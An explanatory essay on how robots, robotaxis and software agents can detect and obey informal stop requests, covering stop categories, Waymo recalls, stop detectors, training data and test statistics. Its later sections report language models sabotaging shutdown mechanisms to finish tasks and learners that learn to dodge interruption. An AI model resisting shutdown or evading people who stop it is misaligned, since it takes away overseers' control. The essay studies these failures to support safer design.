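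All these experiments tested alarms or aids that advised a person, who could ignore them. An operator can't ignore a robot that stops by itself, but can restart it without looking or switch the recognizer off. The calculation can include the risk that staff switch it off. With a *d′* of 2 and a missed stop counted as 100 times as bad as a needless one, the recognizer prevents about 102 units of harm an hour compared with never stopping, or roughly 800 over an eight-hour shift. If one needless stop in 800 annoyed the staff enough to switch the recognizer off for a shift, the harm from each needless stop would double and the threshold would rise from 1% to 2%. At 57 needless stops an hour, staff would switch it off about every other shift, which doesn't seem far-fetched. Logging how often they do so, and how many needless stops they had just dealt with, would test this estimate.

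## How to stop and when to move again

A delivery robot can stop by braking and standing still. Stopping is harder for a humanoid or a drone, which needs power to stay upright or airborne. All of these machines must then work out how long to wait. Two of Waymo's recalls concern cars that correctly slowed or stopped but then moved on too soon.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

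- In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts the power to its motors at once.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine, and their power goes off once it is still.
- In a category 2 stop, the motors brake the machine and keep their power, so they can hold it in position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that a software fault cannot set the machine moving again. A protective stop can be category 2. On Universal Robots' current arms, for example, the emergency stop button triggers a category 1 stop and the safeguard stop is category 2.

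Category 2 is usually the best response to a raised palm or a spoken "wait", because the person may only want a short pause and nothing falls in the meantime. But it relies on the control software, which may be the reason the person wanted a stop. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, addresses this with "monitored standstill". The motors keep their power while a safety function checks that the robot is still and cuts the power if it moves.

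ISO 10218 does not cover service robots that the public can encounter, such as delivery robots on pavements. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids. Cutting the power is the last-resort way to make most machines safe, but a standing humanoid falls over without power.

### When cutting the power does harm

| Machine | If the power goes off | A better way to stop |
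|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with spring-loaded brakes | The brakes clamp and the arm holds its position | Brake along the planned path, then cut the power |
| Arm with a suction gripper | The load may drop | Keep the suction on until the load is on a surface |
| Wheeled robot without a parking brake | It rolls on, perhaps downhill | Brake with the motors, then hold the wheels |
| Humanoid | It falls | Kneel or sit, then cut the power |
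| Drone | It falls | Hover, then land away from people |

A drone that loses power ten metres up hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 14 metres per second. If a humanoid of height *L* topples without bending, its head hits the ground at about √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 metres, that is about 7 metres per second, the speed of an object dropped from 2.5 metres. A humanoid that goes limp would crumple and land more slowly, but it would be hard to predict where.

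The Agility Robotics humanoid that drops to its knees when somebody comes around a corner avoids most of this. Cutting its motor power once it was kneeling would make this a category 1 stop. But kneeling takes longer than freezing and needs a clear patch of floor, so a humanoid on a staircase would need another response.

The right response can also change within a single task. A gripper should hold on to a box when it stops, but should let go if it has caught somebody's finger.

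A car can brake safely and still stop in a bad place, such as on a pedestrian crossing or in front of a fire station. In January 2026, a Waymo in Los Angeles slowed for a police officer directing traffic from the edge of the road. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which reproduces the company's account to the federal regulator, the car began changing lanes as it slowed, stopped partly in the lane to its right, and then collided with an SUV. The report lists the Waymo's speed as zero, so the SUV must have been moving. Nobody reported an injury. Yielding to the officer was reasonable, but a car should finish or abandon a lane change before it stops.

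### How far the machine travels before it stops

A machine that decides to stop keeps moving at full speed until the brakes act, and then slows down. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, travels 0.75 metres before it brakes and 0.56 metres while braking, or about 1.3 metres in all. The table shows how the distance changes if one of these values changes.

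| Change | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 m | 0.56 m | 1.3 m |
| Half the delay | 0.38 m | 0.56 m | 0.9 m |
| Twice the braking | 0.75 m | 0.28 m | 1.0 m |
| Half the speed | 0.38 m | 0.14 m | 0.5 m |
| A delay of 2.3 seconds | 3.45 m | 0.56 m | 4.0 m |

The last row uses the delay from the earlier example of a voice system that waits for 0.8 seconds of silence. Better brakes would hardly help that robot, since it covers nearly all of its stopping distance during the delay. In the other cases, halving the speed helps most because it shortens both the distance traveled during the delay and the braking distance. This is another reason to slow down at the first sign of a request.

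These distances assume that the person stands still. The robot in the first row takes 1.25 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at the same speed covers 1.9 metres in that time, so the robot would have to begin responding when they were at least 3.2 metres apart.

Hard braking can spill a drink that a robot is carrying. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the drink's surface tilts by about 12 degrees, so in a cup 8 centimetres wide it rises 8 millimetres at the edge, and sloshing can raise it further. At twice the deceleration it rises 16 millimetres, enough to spill most full cups. A robot carrying hot coffee could brake gently for someone across the room and hard for someone within a metre or two, since a spill is better than a collision.

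Cutting the power does not always give the shortest stop. A wheeled robot with rolling resistance equal to 2% of its weight slows at only about 0.2 metres per second squared when neither its motors nor its brakes are slowing it. From 1.5 metres per second, it would coast for almost six metres.

### Stopping a software agent partway through a change

A software agent has no momentum, but it can also stop at a bad moment. Unix-like operating systems offer three ways to halt a program that resemble the three stop categories. SIGKILL ends the program immediately, before it can clean up, like a category 0 stop. SIGTERM is a request to finish any necessary work and exit, like a category 1 stop. SIGSTOP freezes the program but keeps its memory intact so it can continue later, much like a category 2 stop, which leaves a robot powered and ready.

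A common compromise is to send SIGTERM first, then SIGKILL if the program is still running after a grace period. Docker, a tool for running programs in isolation, waits ten seconds by default. That is reasonable for a program saving a file but too long for one deleting a hundred emails a second, so the surrounding software should block new deletions as soon as the stop request arrives and use the grace period only for cleanup.

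The simplest place to halt an agent is between steps, after one command finishes and before the next begins. This works well if every step is short, because short steps can limit how much an agent does after it is told to stop, just as a low speed limits how far a robot moves. An agent that deletes emails in batches of ten can stop after at most nine unwanted deletions, but one that deletes a thousand with a single command needs a way to cancel it partway through.

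Cancelling a command can leave work half done. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 invoices from one system to another. If it deletes each original before saving the copy, a stop between the two steps loses an invoice. If it saves the copy first, the same stop leaves only a harmless duplicate. When changing the order of steps isn't enough, a database transaction often solves the problem. It groups several changes so that they all take effect or, if the transaction is interrupted, none do.

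Transactions cannot take back a payment or an email that has already reached someone else. The usual remedy is a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, but this requires the agent to act again just after the user has asked it to stop. When Yue typed "Stop don't do anything", an agent that began restoring her deleted messages would have been helpful in one sense, but it would have disobeyed her instruction. It could also have made matters worse if it had misunderstood what went wrong. A better rule is to do only the cleanup needed to avoid a broken state, report what changed, and offer to undo the rest.

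The stop also has to stay in effect after the program that received it exits. Many agents run on a schedule or start when a message arrives, so an agent that halts at 6:03 may start the same job again at 7:00. The software should check whether a stop is still in effect before every run. If the user lifts the stop, the agent should check what has changed before continuing, because someone may have moved files or answered emails in the meantime.

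### Cars that stopped and then set off again

On 20 November 2026, Waymo announced two robotaxi recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem that had already led California to ban Waymo's cars from freeways. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

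Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because they might not stay stationary after first stopping for an officer's hand signals, according to 界面's Chinese news report on the federal recall notice, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall covers cars with software older than a release of 17 September. These appear to be the whole fleet, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

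A May 2026 crash in Austin, Texas, shows how such an error can happen. Another *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) from Platform Aeronaut describes a Waymo that stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. After the cross traffic cleared, the Waymo drove into the junction and collided with a car that an officer had directed to cross. The report lists the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing.

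This may not have been the collision behind the recall, because the account does not mention a hidden officer. The car may have treated the gap in traffic as permission to go, which would be sensible at a stop sign. At a junction under police control, though, a gap is weak evidence of permission, because officers often clear the junction before sending the next stream of traffic through.

Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses a year earlier. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus but then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation the next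 month (NHTSA, 2025).

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature that keeps cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle and should move on. The feature predated the problem, which began with a release that Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior.

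This failure differs from the one with the officer. The flashing lights and the stop arm could be in plain view the whole time, but the software gave getting out of the way priority over staying stopped for the bus. The fix was to remove that priority. More generally, once a machine has accepted a request to stop, an ordinary goal such as keeping traffic moving should not be able to override it. Avoiding an imminent crash is one of the few good reasons to override it.

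The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations linked to this behaviour, but no collisions. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month and asked the company to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused operations at pick-up and drop-off times, citing a letter that documented 19 incidents in Austin.

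A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles that might pass a school bus "after initially slowing or stopping". Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public, that Waymo reports no citations since March, and that the inquiry is not a finding against the company.

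The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly twelve months then passed before the inquiry. If the rate had not changed, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the real share was 60%, the monthly rate fell by about three quarters. The fix clearly did not eliminate the problem, but without the total or the exact share, outsiders cannot tell whether it mostly worked or mostly failed.

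### What should count as permission to move

Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, "What happens if the car loses sight of the person directing traffic?" The answer depends on which of three rules the machine follows: resume when the signal disappears, resume only when someone explicitly releases it, or move only while someone keeps signalling it to move.

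| Event | Resumes when the signal disappears | Resumes only on release | Moves only while signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van hides the officer | Drives off | Stays | Stays |
| The signaller lowers an arm and walks away | Drives off | Waits, perhaps for a long time | Stays until someone signals it to move |
| The detector sees a stop signal that isn't there | Stops briefly | Stops until someone releases it | Stops briefly, if it also obeys stop signals |
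| The detector sees a "go" signal that isn't there | Not applicable | May restart wrongly | Moves although nobody asked |

The first rule treats a missing signal as a withdrawn one. This works for an automatic door, which can detect whether anyone is still in the way. It doesn't work for a raised palm, because people lower their arms after a second or two whether or not they still want the robot to wait. It is also unsafe when a van, a dirty lens or a detection error could hide the signal.

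A rough calculation shows how long a car should keep obeying a stop signal it can no longer see. Suppose an officer holds back each stream of traffic for 30 seconds on average, and is equally likely to change the signal in any second. If a van hides the officer and the car learns nothing else, the probability that the stop still applies after *t* seconds is exp(−*t*/30). This is 90% after three seconds and 37% after 30 seconds. If driving off too soon is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait until the probability falls to about 0.1%, which takes almost three and a half minutes.

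The car would rarely have to wait that long, because the van would move on or the officer would wave the neighbouring lane through. Waiting also does more harm as a queue builds up behind the car, which the calculation doesn't include. But a few seconds without a view of the officer is far too short a time to justify setting off.

The EU's machinery law applies the second rule to emergency stops, and the robot arm that halts at "STOP" and waits for "OKAY" follows a version of it. The rule protects against hidden signals, but it requires somebody to be available to give the release, and the woman on the pavement may have left before the robot determines that it needs her permission to continue.

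Remote staff can give the release instead, unless too many machines send requests at once. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and some stood at dark junctions and held up traffic. If 200 cars sent requests within ten minutes and each took one minute to handle, the company would need at least 20 people on duty to keep up.

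Requiring staff to release a stopped robot also makes every needless stop more harmful. Suppose a needless stop lasts five seconds if the robot may continue by itself but two minutes if it has to wait for a member of staff. If the harm is proportional to the time lost, it rises 24-fold. A missed stop that was 100 times as bad as a needless one is then only about four times as bad, and the probability of a stop request at which the robot should stop rises from 1% to 19%. A strict release rule could therefore keep a robot from stopping for many half-raised hands.

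The conditions for moving again should depend on how strong the evidence was that someone wanted the robot to stop. A robot that pauses because of an unclear movement could wait a few seconds, look again and continue slowly if nothing else suggests a request to stop. After a shouted "stop" or a firm push, it should wait until someone gives it permission to move. If the person who stopped it has clearly walked away and the path is clear, a delivery robot could ask its remote staff whether to continue.

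### Moving only while someone signals

The third rule reverses the burden, since the machine needs a continuing reason to move. An enabling switch works this way, and so did the wheeled robot that the man with quadriplegia drove between rooms. Song and colleagues applied the idea to a rail that carries their radar-controlled arm from side to side. A recognized gesture sets the rail moving at a speed *v*ₙₒₘ, and the speed then falls smoothly to zero over a time *T* unless the radar detects another gesture:

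*v*(*t*) = *v*ₙₒₘ × ½ [1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)]

Here *t* is the time since the last gesture, and the speed stays at zero once *t* reaches *T*. Each new gesture resets *t* to zero. When *t* is *T*/2, the arm is moving at half speed, and the distance it covers after the last gesture is *v*ₙₒₘ*T*/2. If *v*ₙₒₘ is 20 centimetres per second and *T* is one second, the arm travels 10 centimetres.

A shorter *T* stops the arm sooner but makes its movement less even. If the radar recognizes a continuing gesture every quarter of a second, the arm's speed drops to 85% between detections when *T* is one second, and to 96% when *T* is two seconds. The two-second setting doubles the distance the arm travels after the person stops signalling.

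With this rule, the arm stops if the operator faints or their hand leaves the radar's view. A missed gesture only slows the arm. The dangerous error is a false detection, which keeps the arm moving or starts it when nobody asked.

The same arm has an emergency stop gesture, which makes the motion controller quickly reduce the arm's speed to zero. If the motors then keep their power, this is a category 2 stop and would not qualify as an emergency stop under IEC 60204-1.

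Moving only while signalled suits a trained operator who steers one machine, but it would not suit a delivery robot, which has to travel long stretches without anyone waving it along. The robot could still use the rule for a short time after a stop. If the woman on the pavement beckons it past her, it could creep forward while she keeps beckoning and halt if her hand drops before it has passed. Her gesture permits the robot to move but does not oblige it to, so it should first check that nobody has stepped in front of it while it waited.

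## Training and testing machines to heed informal stops

Developers usually teach a robot arm a task by steering it through the motions many times and recording the camera images and movements. Each recording has one instruction and runs to the end, so it rarely shows what to do when somebody interrupts. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that such recordings teach robots to ignore later instructions. Once the gripper is beside a bowl, the network can predict the next movement from the image alone, so training does little to make it use the words.

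They measure this with the conditional mutual information *I*(*A*; *L* | *S*), which is how much knowing the instruction *L* reduces uncertainty about the action *A* when the situation *S* is already known. If it is zero, the robot does the same thing in a given situation whatever anyone tells it. They also told three vision-language-action models to switch to a new task partway through another. The models completed the new task 25%, 30% and 40% of the time on average, compared with more than 90% for each model when the instruction stayed the same.

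*DeRail* (2026) found that a simulated robot arm kept moving after being told to remain still, although stopping ought to be easier than switching tasks because the robot only has to do nothing. The paper tested OpenVLA-OFT, one of the same three models, after training it further on 50 ordinary recordings and 100 short examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm did not move. The test gave that instruction at five different points in each of ten tasks. The arm moved an average of 8 centimetres in the first second. After five seconds, it was an average of 23 centimetres from its position when the instruction changed, and at least 10 centimetres away in all 50 trials.

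In a related test, the researchers changed the instruction to "remain still" while the arm was approaching a bowl, and the arm lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. When they hid everything except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17. When they froze the camera images at the starting view, the arm kept moving but never lifted the bowl. The sight of a gripper close to a bowl seems enough to trigger the rest of the grasp.

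### Adding interruptions to the data

Developers have several ways to supply the missing interruptions:

- **Staged interruptions.** People interrupt a real robot while it works. The images and sounds are realistic, but collecting them is slow, and volunteers who have agreed to interrupt a robot are usually calm.
- **Simulation.** Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, built 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person blocks the robot's way, moves things or works nearby. The robot's own progress triggers the person's actions, so the disturbance can come in the middle of a grasp. The same method could produce thousands of raised palms, though only in the forms somebody had thought to include.
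- **Relabelled recordings.** Inserting "Stop!" into existing recordings, as Liu and colleagues did for the humanoid system VITA-E, is cheap and works for words. It teaches nothing about gestures or faces, because nobody in the recording was trying to stop the robot.
- **Synthesized switches.** Chen, Tian and colleagues computed paths from the middle of one task to the middle of another and trained on them. This raised the success rate for switching by about 10 percentage points in simulation.

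Too much training on danger can cause needless stops. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. On tasks shown as a sequence of images, training reduced how often the model carried on when some intervention was called for from 23% to zero, but increased how often it held back when carrying on was safe from 47% to 72%. Training data for stops therefore need many examples of people waving, chatting and scratching their heads while the robot rightly continues.

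### A separate detector or one model for everything

VITA-E halted in all 30 of its spoken-stop trials, while the arm in *DeRail*, controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, never stayed still. The models and tests were different, but it probably matters that OpenVLA-OFT had to keep the arm still through its movement commands, while VITA-E's listening model only had to output a halt marker for ordinary software to carry out.

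*DeRail* also traced where instructions lose their influence inside another model, π₀.₅. The researchers compared the model's internal signals under four instructions, early in a movement and again when the gripper was near a bottle. Near the bottle, the differences between instructions were still 90–95% as strong as before in the part that processes language, but only 16–19% as strong in the part that generates movement. The detailed comparison covered a single movement, and a second one showed the same pattern. If the pattern holds generally, a robot can register "stop" and still hardly change its arm's movement.

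A separate detector avoids this problem by cutting off the main model's movement commands. It can also be faster. In *Tripwire*, a small monitoring program runs while the robot moves and sends simple questions, such as where a person is, to a compact vision-language model. On a real arm, one check took 0.24 seconds on average, while the main agent took 4.3 seconds to decide. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 6 centimetres during the check and more than a metre while the main agent decides.

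When a person blocked the arm, the monitored robot finished its task without touching them in 13 of 20 trials. A version whose main agent looked only between actions never did. The monitored robot also halts if the monitoring program crashes or takes too long, which is a sensible precaution because a failed monitor would otherwise look the same as one that had detected nothing.

| | Separate stop detector | One model for everything |
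|---|---|---|
| **Response time** | One quick check | May have to wait for the model's next decision |
| **Context** | Little, so it may halt for "don't stop" | Can use the task and the conversation |
| **If the main model misunderstands** | Can still halt the robot | The robot carries on |
| **When developers update the main model** | The detector stays the same | Developers must repeat the whole stop test |

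A stop detector's independence from the main model matters as much as its speed. VITA-E runs two copies of one model, so both will probably misunderstand the same phrases. In *Tripwire*, the main agent writes the monitoring program and rewrites it as the task changes. This works well for avoiding collisions, but a program that tracks only people's distance will not respond to a palm raised across the room.

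Chen, Zong and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that held the robot still whenever a person was within 0.6 metres. Under this rule, the robot avoided contact in 86.0% of scenes, compared with 81.3% for the rewritten programs, but completed only 16.1% of its tasks, compared with 38.7%. A fixed detector for stop requests should reduce task completion much less, since people stand near a robot far more often than they ask it to stop.

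*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers put shutdown and override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop. A good design for a robot lets either the detector or the main model trigger a halt that the other cannot cancel. The main model can then catch remarks that need context, and the detector can catch shouts that the main model misses.

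Developers can also separate the stopping movement from the task. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains one stopping behaviour that works after many tasks without retraining. Two learned estimates predict whether the humanoid can stop from its current posture without falling. If either predicts that it cannot, the robot switches to a controlled fall.

### What a robot can learn from being stopped

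A stop ends one movement, but it can also tell the robot something about what the person wants in general. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a halt as a choice between two options, switching the robot off and doing nothing. If the person does nothing, the robot finishes its planned path. If they switch it off, it stays where it is for the rest of the time. The probability that they halt it is

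P(off) = exp(*βS*) / [exp(*βS*) + exp(*βG*)]

- *S* is how good the person considers the path on which the robot stays put.
- *G* is how good they consider the path it was going to follow.
- *β* describes how reliably they choose the better option. At zero they might as well toss a coin, and at very high values they always choose correctly.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug with a tray of drinks and estimates a 10% chance that its owner minds. Standing still is worth 0 in either case. Crossing is worth 2 if the owner doesn't mind and −3 if they do. With *β* = 1, an owner who doesn't mind would halt the robot 12% of the time, perhaps because the phone rang, and one who minds would halt it 95% of the time. A halt is about eight times as likely if the owner minds, so it raises the robot's estimate from 10% to 47%. A second halt at the same place raises it to 88%.

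A robot can't be certain that an informal signal was a request to stop. If its detector catches 80% of real requests but also reports a request on 20% of crossings where nobody made one, a detection raises the estimate only to 24%. If the robot ignored these errors, it would gradually learn preferences that people don't have.

Under the formula, the absence of a halt is also evidence. If the robot crosses the rug and the owner does nothing, the estimate falls from 10% to below 1%. This drop is reasonable if the owner was watching and could have stopped the robot. It would be a bad mistake if the person was a bystander who did not know how to stop the robot, or whose raised palm it missed. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with worse goals than a designer would have written by hand.

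A halt also doesn't show what was wrong. The owner may have minded the rug, the speed or the tilt of the tray. A push is more informative because it has a direction, which Jeon and colleagues use to estimate the path the person would have preferred. They suggest that the choice between halting and correcting a robot is also informative, since someone who switches it off presumably thought a small correction would not be enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same formula for halts alongside demonstrations and selects the environments and feedback that reveal most about what the person wants.

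### When a learner treats stops as losses

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. If it earns reward only for finishing a task, each stop delays or prevents that reward, so it may learn to avoid being stopped. A delivery robot might learn to take a longer route around a school where children often halt it, which would do little harm, but it might also learn to speed past people before they can raise a hand.

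*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

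They proved that some learning algorithms avoid this bias. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), the reward a machine can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, both move the old value towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the value of the **best** next action
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × the value of the **actual** next action

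Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot can pass close to a person or take a detour worth 6. Once it is close, continuing is worth 10 and halting is worth 0, and the person halts it half the time. With *γ* = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning values the close route at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot learns to pass close. Sarsa averages in the forced halts and values the same route at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot learns to take the detour and avoid the person who stops it.

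Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it if the update after an interruption uses an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen, instead of the forced halt.

The proofs need conditions that a real robot would struggle to meet. The machine must be able to get from any situation to any other, and it must try every action in every situation infinitely often, so it must sometimes ignore a stop while it is learning. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, with the schedule's constant at its maximum, the machine would still ignore one stop in 100 after 10,000 visits to the same situation. That rate is unacceptable for a robot near people, which should obey every stop even if it may never learn what would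 have happened if it had continued.

The result also does not cover policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether these methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly train large language models with methods of this kind.

The two approaches conflict somewhat. A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from a halt and would cross the rug again the next day. A robot that follows Jeon and colleagues would stop crossing the rug, but in the warehouse it might conclude that its owners dislike having boxes carried in, unless it considered rain as a possible reason for the halt. A sensible combination is to let stops change the robot's estimate of what people want but never count the lost time as a penalty, so that the robot could learn to avoid the rug without also learning to avoid being stopped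 by its owner.

Later evidence concerns language models more than robots. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarizes experiments in which some models, in up to 97% of runs, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. These results do not show that training on interrupted tasks caused the sabotage. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests deployed agents that have had no interruptibility training. It compares a halt in the agent's instructions with one in the output of the system the agent is using.

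### What a sound test measures

A test of stopping has to count both missed requests and needless stops. Suppose one detector misses 5% of requests and stops needlessly 60 times an hour, while another misses 12% and stops needlessly once an hour. These figures don't show which detector is better, because the first might miss 30% if its developers adjusted it to stop needlessly only once an hour. A fair comparison sets both detectors to the same rate of needless stops and then compares their misses. Tests of voice models already measure both kinds of error. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) scores a model on stopping for interruptions and on continuing through an "uh-huh".

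Tests should measure delay from the start of the signal until the machine is standing still, and they should set a deadline. Dong and colleagues set no deadline when they tested whether voice models stop talking, so a model that fell silent several seconds late still passed. The commercial models' perfect scores are therefore less impressive than they look. Their test also checks whether a model stays silent while the user is still speaking, and a robot test should likewise check that the machine stays still.

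The people in the test should not appear in the training data, and nobody should tell them which signal to use. Researchers could have volunteers share a task with a slow, light robot, make the robot do something harmless but plainly unwanted, and record how the volunteers respond. The volunteers could then watch the video and mark when they first wanted the robot to stop, which would also capture requests the researchers had missed.

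### How many trials are enough

A machine can catch every stop request in a small test and still have a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the result. This bound is about 3/*n*, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 trials with no misses, or about 475 with one.

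| Test without a miss | Trials | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that halts at "STOP" | 3 | 63% |
| VITA-E's spoken emergency stop | 30 | 10% |
| Hypothetical larger test | 300 | 1% |
| Hypothetical very large test | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials. The same reasoning applies to gestures. All 19 people in the American drone study held out a palm to stop the drone, but up to 15% of similar people could still do something else.

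The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated attempts by the same person are not. If ten people each make 30 attempts, and any two attempts by one person have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 4%. Testing more people lowers the bound much more than adding attempts per person.

A similar rule applies to needless stops. If a robot works for *T* hours without one, the 95% upper bound on its rate of needless stops is about 3/*T* per hour. Showing that it averages fewer than one per eight-hour shift therefore takes about 24 hours of ordinary operation without a needless stop.

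### Whose signals a machine is likely to miss

A detector can have a low average miss rate and still often miss requests from a small group of people. Suppose it misses 15% of requests from one person in twenty and 0.25% from everyone else, for an overall miss rate of just under 1%. A representative test with 300 people would include about 15 from the first group, and the detector would have a 9% chance of catching all 15 requests. To show a miss rate below 1% for that group, researchers would need to test about 300 people from it.

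Speech recognizers generally make more errors with unfamiliar accents, children's speech and speech affected by conditions such as cerebral palsy, largely because their training recordings contain less of it. Error rates for "stop" may differ from those for speech in general, since one short word may be easier or harder to recognize than a sentence. There is almost no direct evidence on stop requests, and the tests of spoken stops on robots are too small to show differences between groups of speakers.

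A detector trained on raised palms could easily miss a deaf person signing "stop" in American Sign Language, which involves bringing the edge of one flat hand down onto the other palm. It could also trigger needless stops when two people sign to each other near the robot, because many signs use open hands. Developers need recordings of signers both addressing the robot and talking to each other.

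For people with limited movement, the best evidence is still the twelve-day study of the man with quadriplegia, which relied on frequent retraining. A system not adapted to him would probably have done much worse. Someone with a milder limitation, such as a stiff shoulder, may be able to raise a hand only to head height when asking a car to stop, and so appear to be thanking the driver.

A home robot could let its regular users record their own stop signals, such as a particular sound or a small head movement. A delivery robot can't do this for the strangers it meets, so its developers have to recruit a wide range of people to help train and test it before deploying it.

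### What robot safety benchmarks leave out

Several recent benchmarks test whether a robot's model accepts the right instructions. *Inspect Robots* (2026) measures how often models refuse four unsafe instructions, and *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) covers harmless instructions that are ambiguous or impossible to carry out. *EmbodiSafety* has 1,632 tasks and six possible responses, including asking for clarification, recovering from a failure and calling for human help, but none of the six is stopping because a person has signalled.

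Other benchmarks deal with danger as it unfolds. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify the last moment in a video when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. That kind of timing is useful for stopping, but the models had to recognize a hazard, not a request. In *Tripwire*, simulated people get in the robot's way but never ask it to stop.

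Two benchmarks come closer:

- *HRIBench* (2025) asks whether models can recognize gestures, gaze and other nonverbal cues, and whether a person is directing them at the robot or at somebody else. The models answer questions about what they see, and no robot has to stop.
- *VideoFDB* (2026) includes raised hands, head shakes and "stop" gestures, and expects a response within about 1 to 1.5 seconds. It gives little credit to a model that was already silent. However, it tests conversational agents, which only have to stop talking.

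None of these benchmarks measures whether a moving robot stops when a person signals informally. The simulated kitchens in *Tripwire* would be a good starting point because they already include a moving robot and a person animated from motion-capture recordings. Researchers could have that person raise a palm at the robot in some scenes and wave to a neighbour in others, then record how often the robot misses the signal, how often it stops needlessly, and how far it travels after the signal.

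## Whether an ambiguous signal should stop the machine by default

However good its software is, a delivery robot will sometimes see a gesture it can't interpret, such as a half-raised hand from someone talking on the phone. Its designers have to decide in advance what it should do then.

The main argument for stopping is that a pause, unlike an injury, is usually reversible. A robot that pauses needlessly can start moving again a few seconds later, and the pause gives it time to find out what the person meant.

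The person may also have seen something the machine can't detect. Suppose a bystander notices a toddler crawling behind a reversing robot. If the robot's sensors had detected the toddler, it would have stopped already, so the bystander's signal matters most when the sensors show nothing wrong. A robot that stopped only after its own sensors confirmed the danger would ignore the signal in those cases.

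### Rules for cranes and trains

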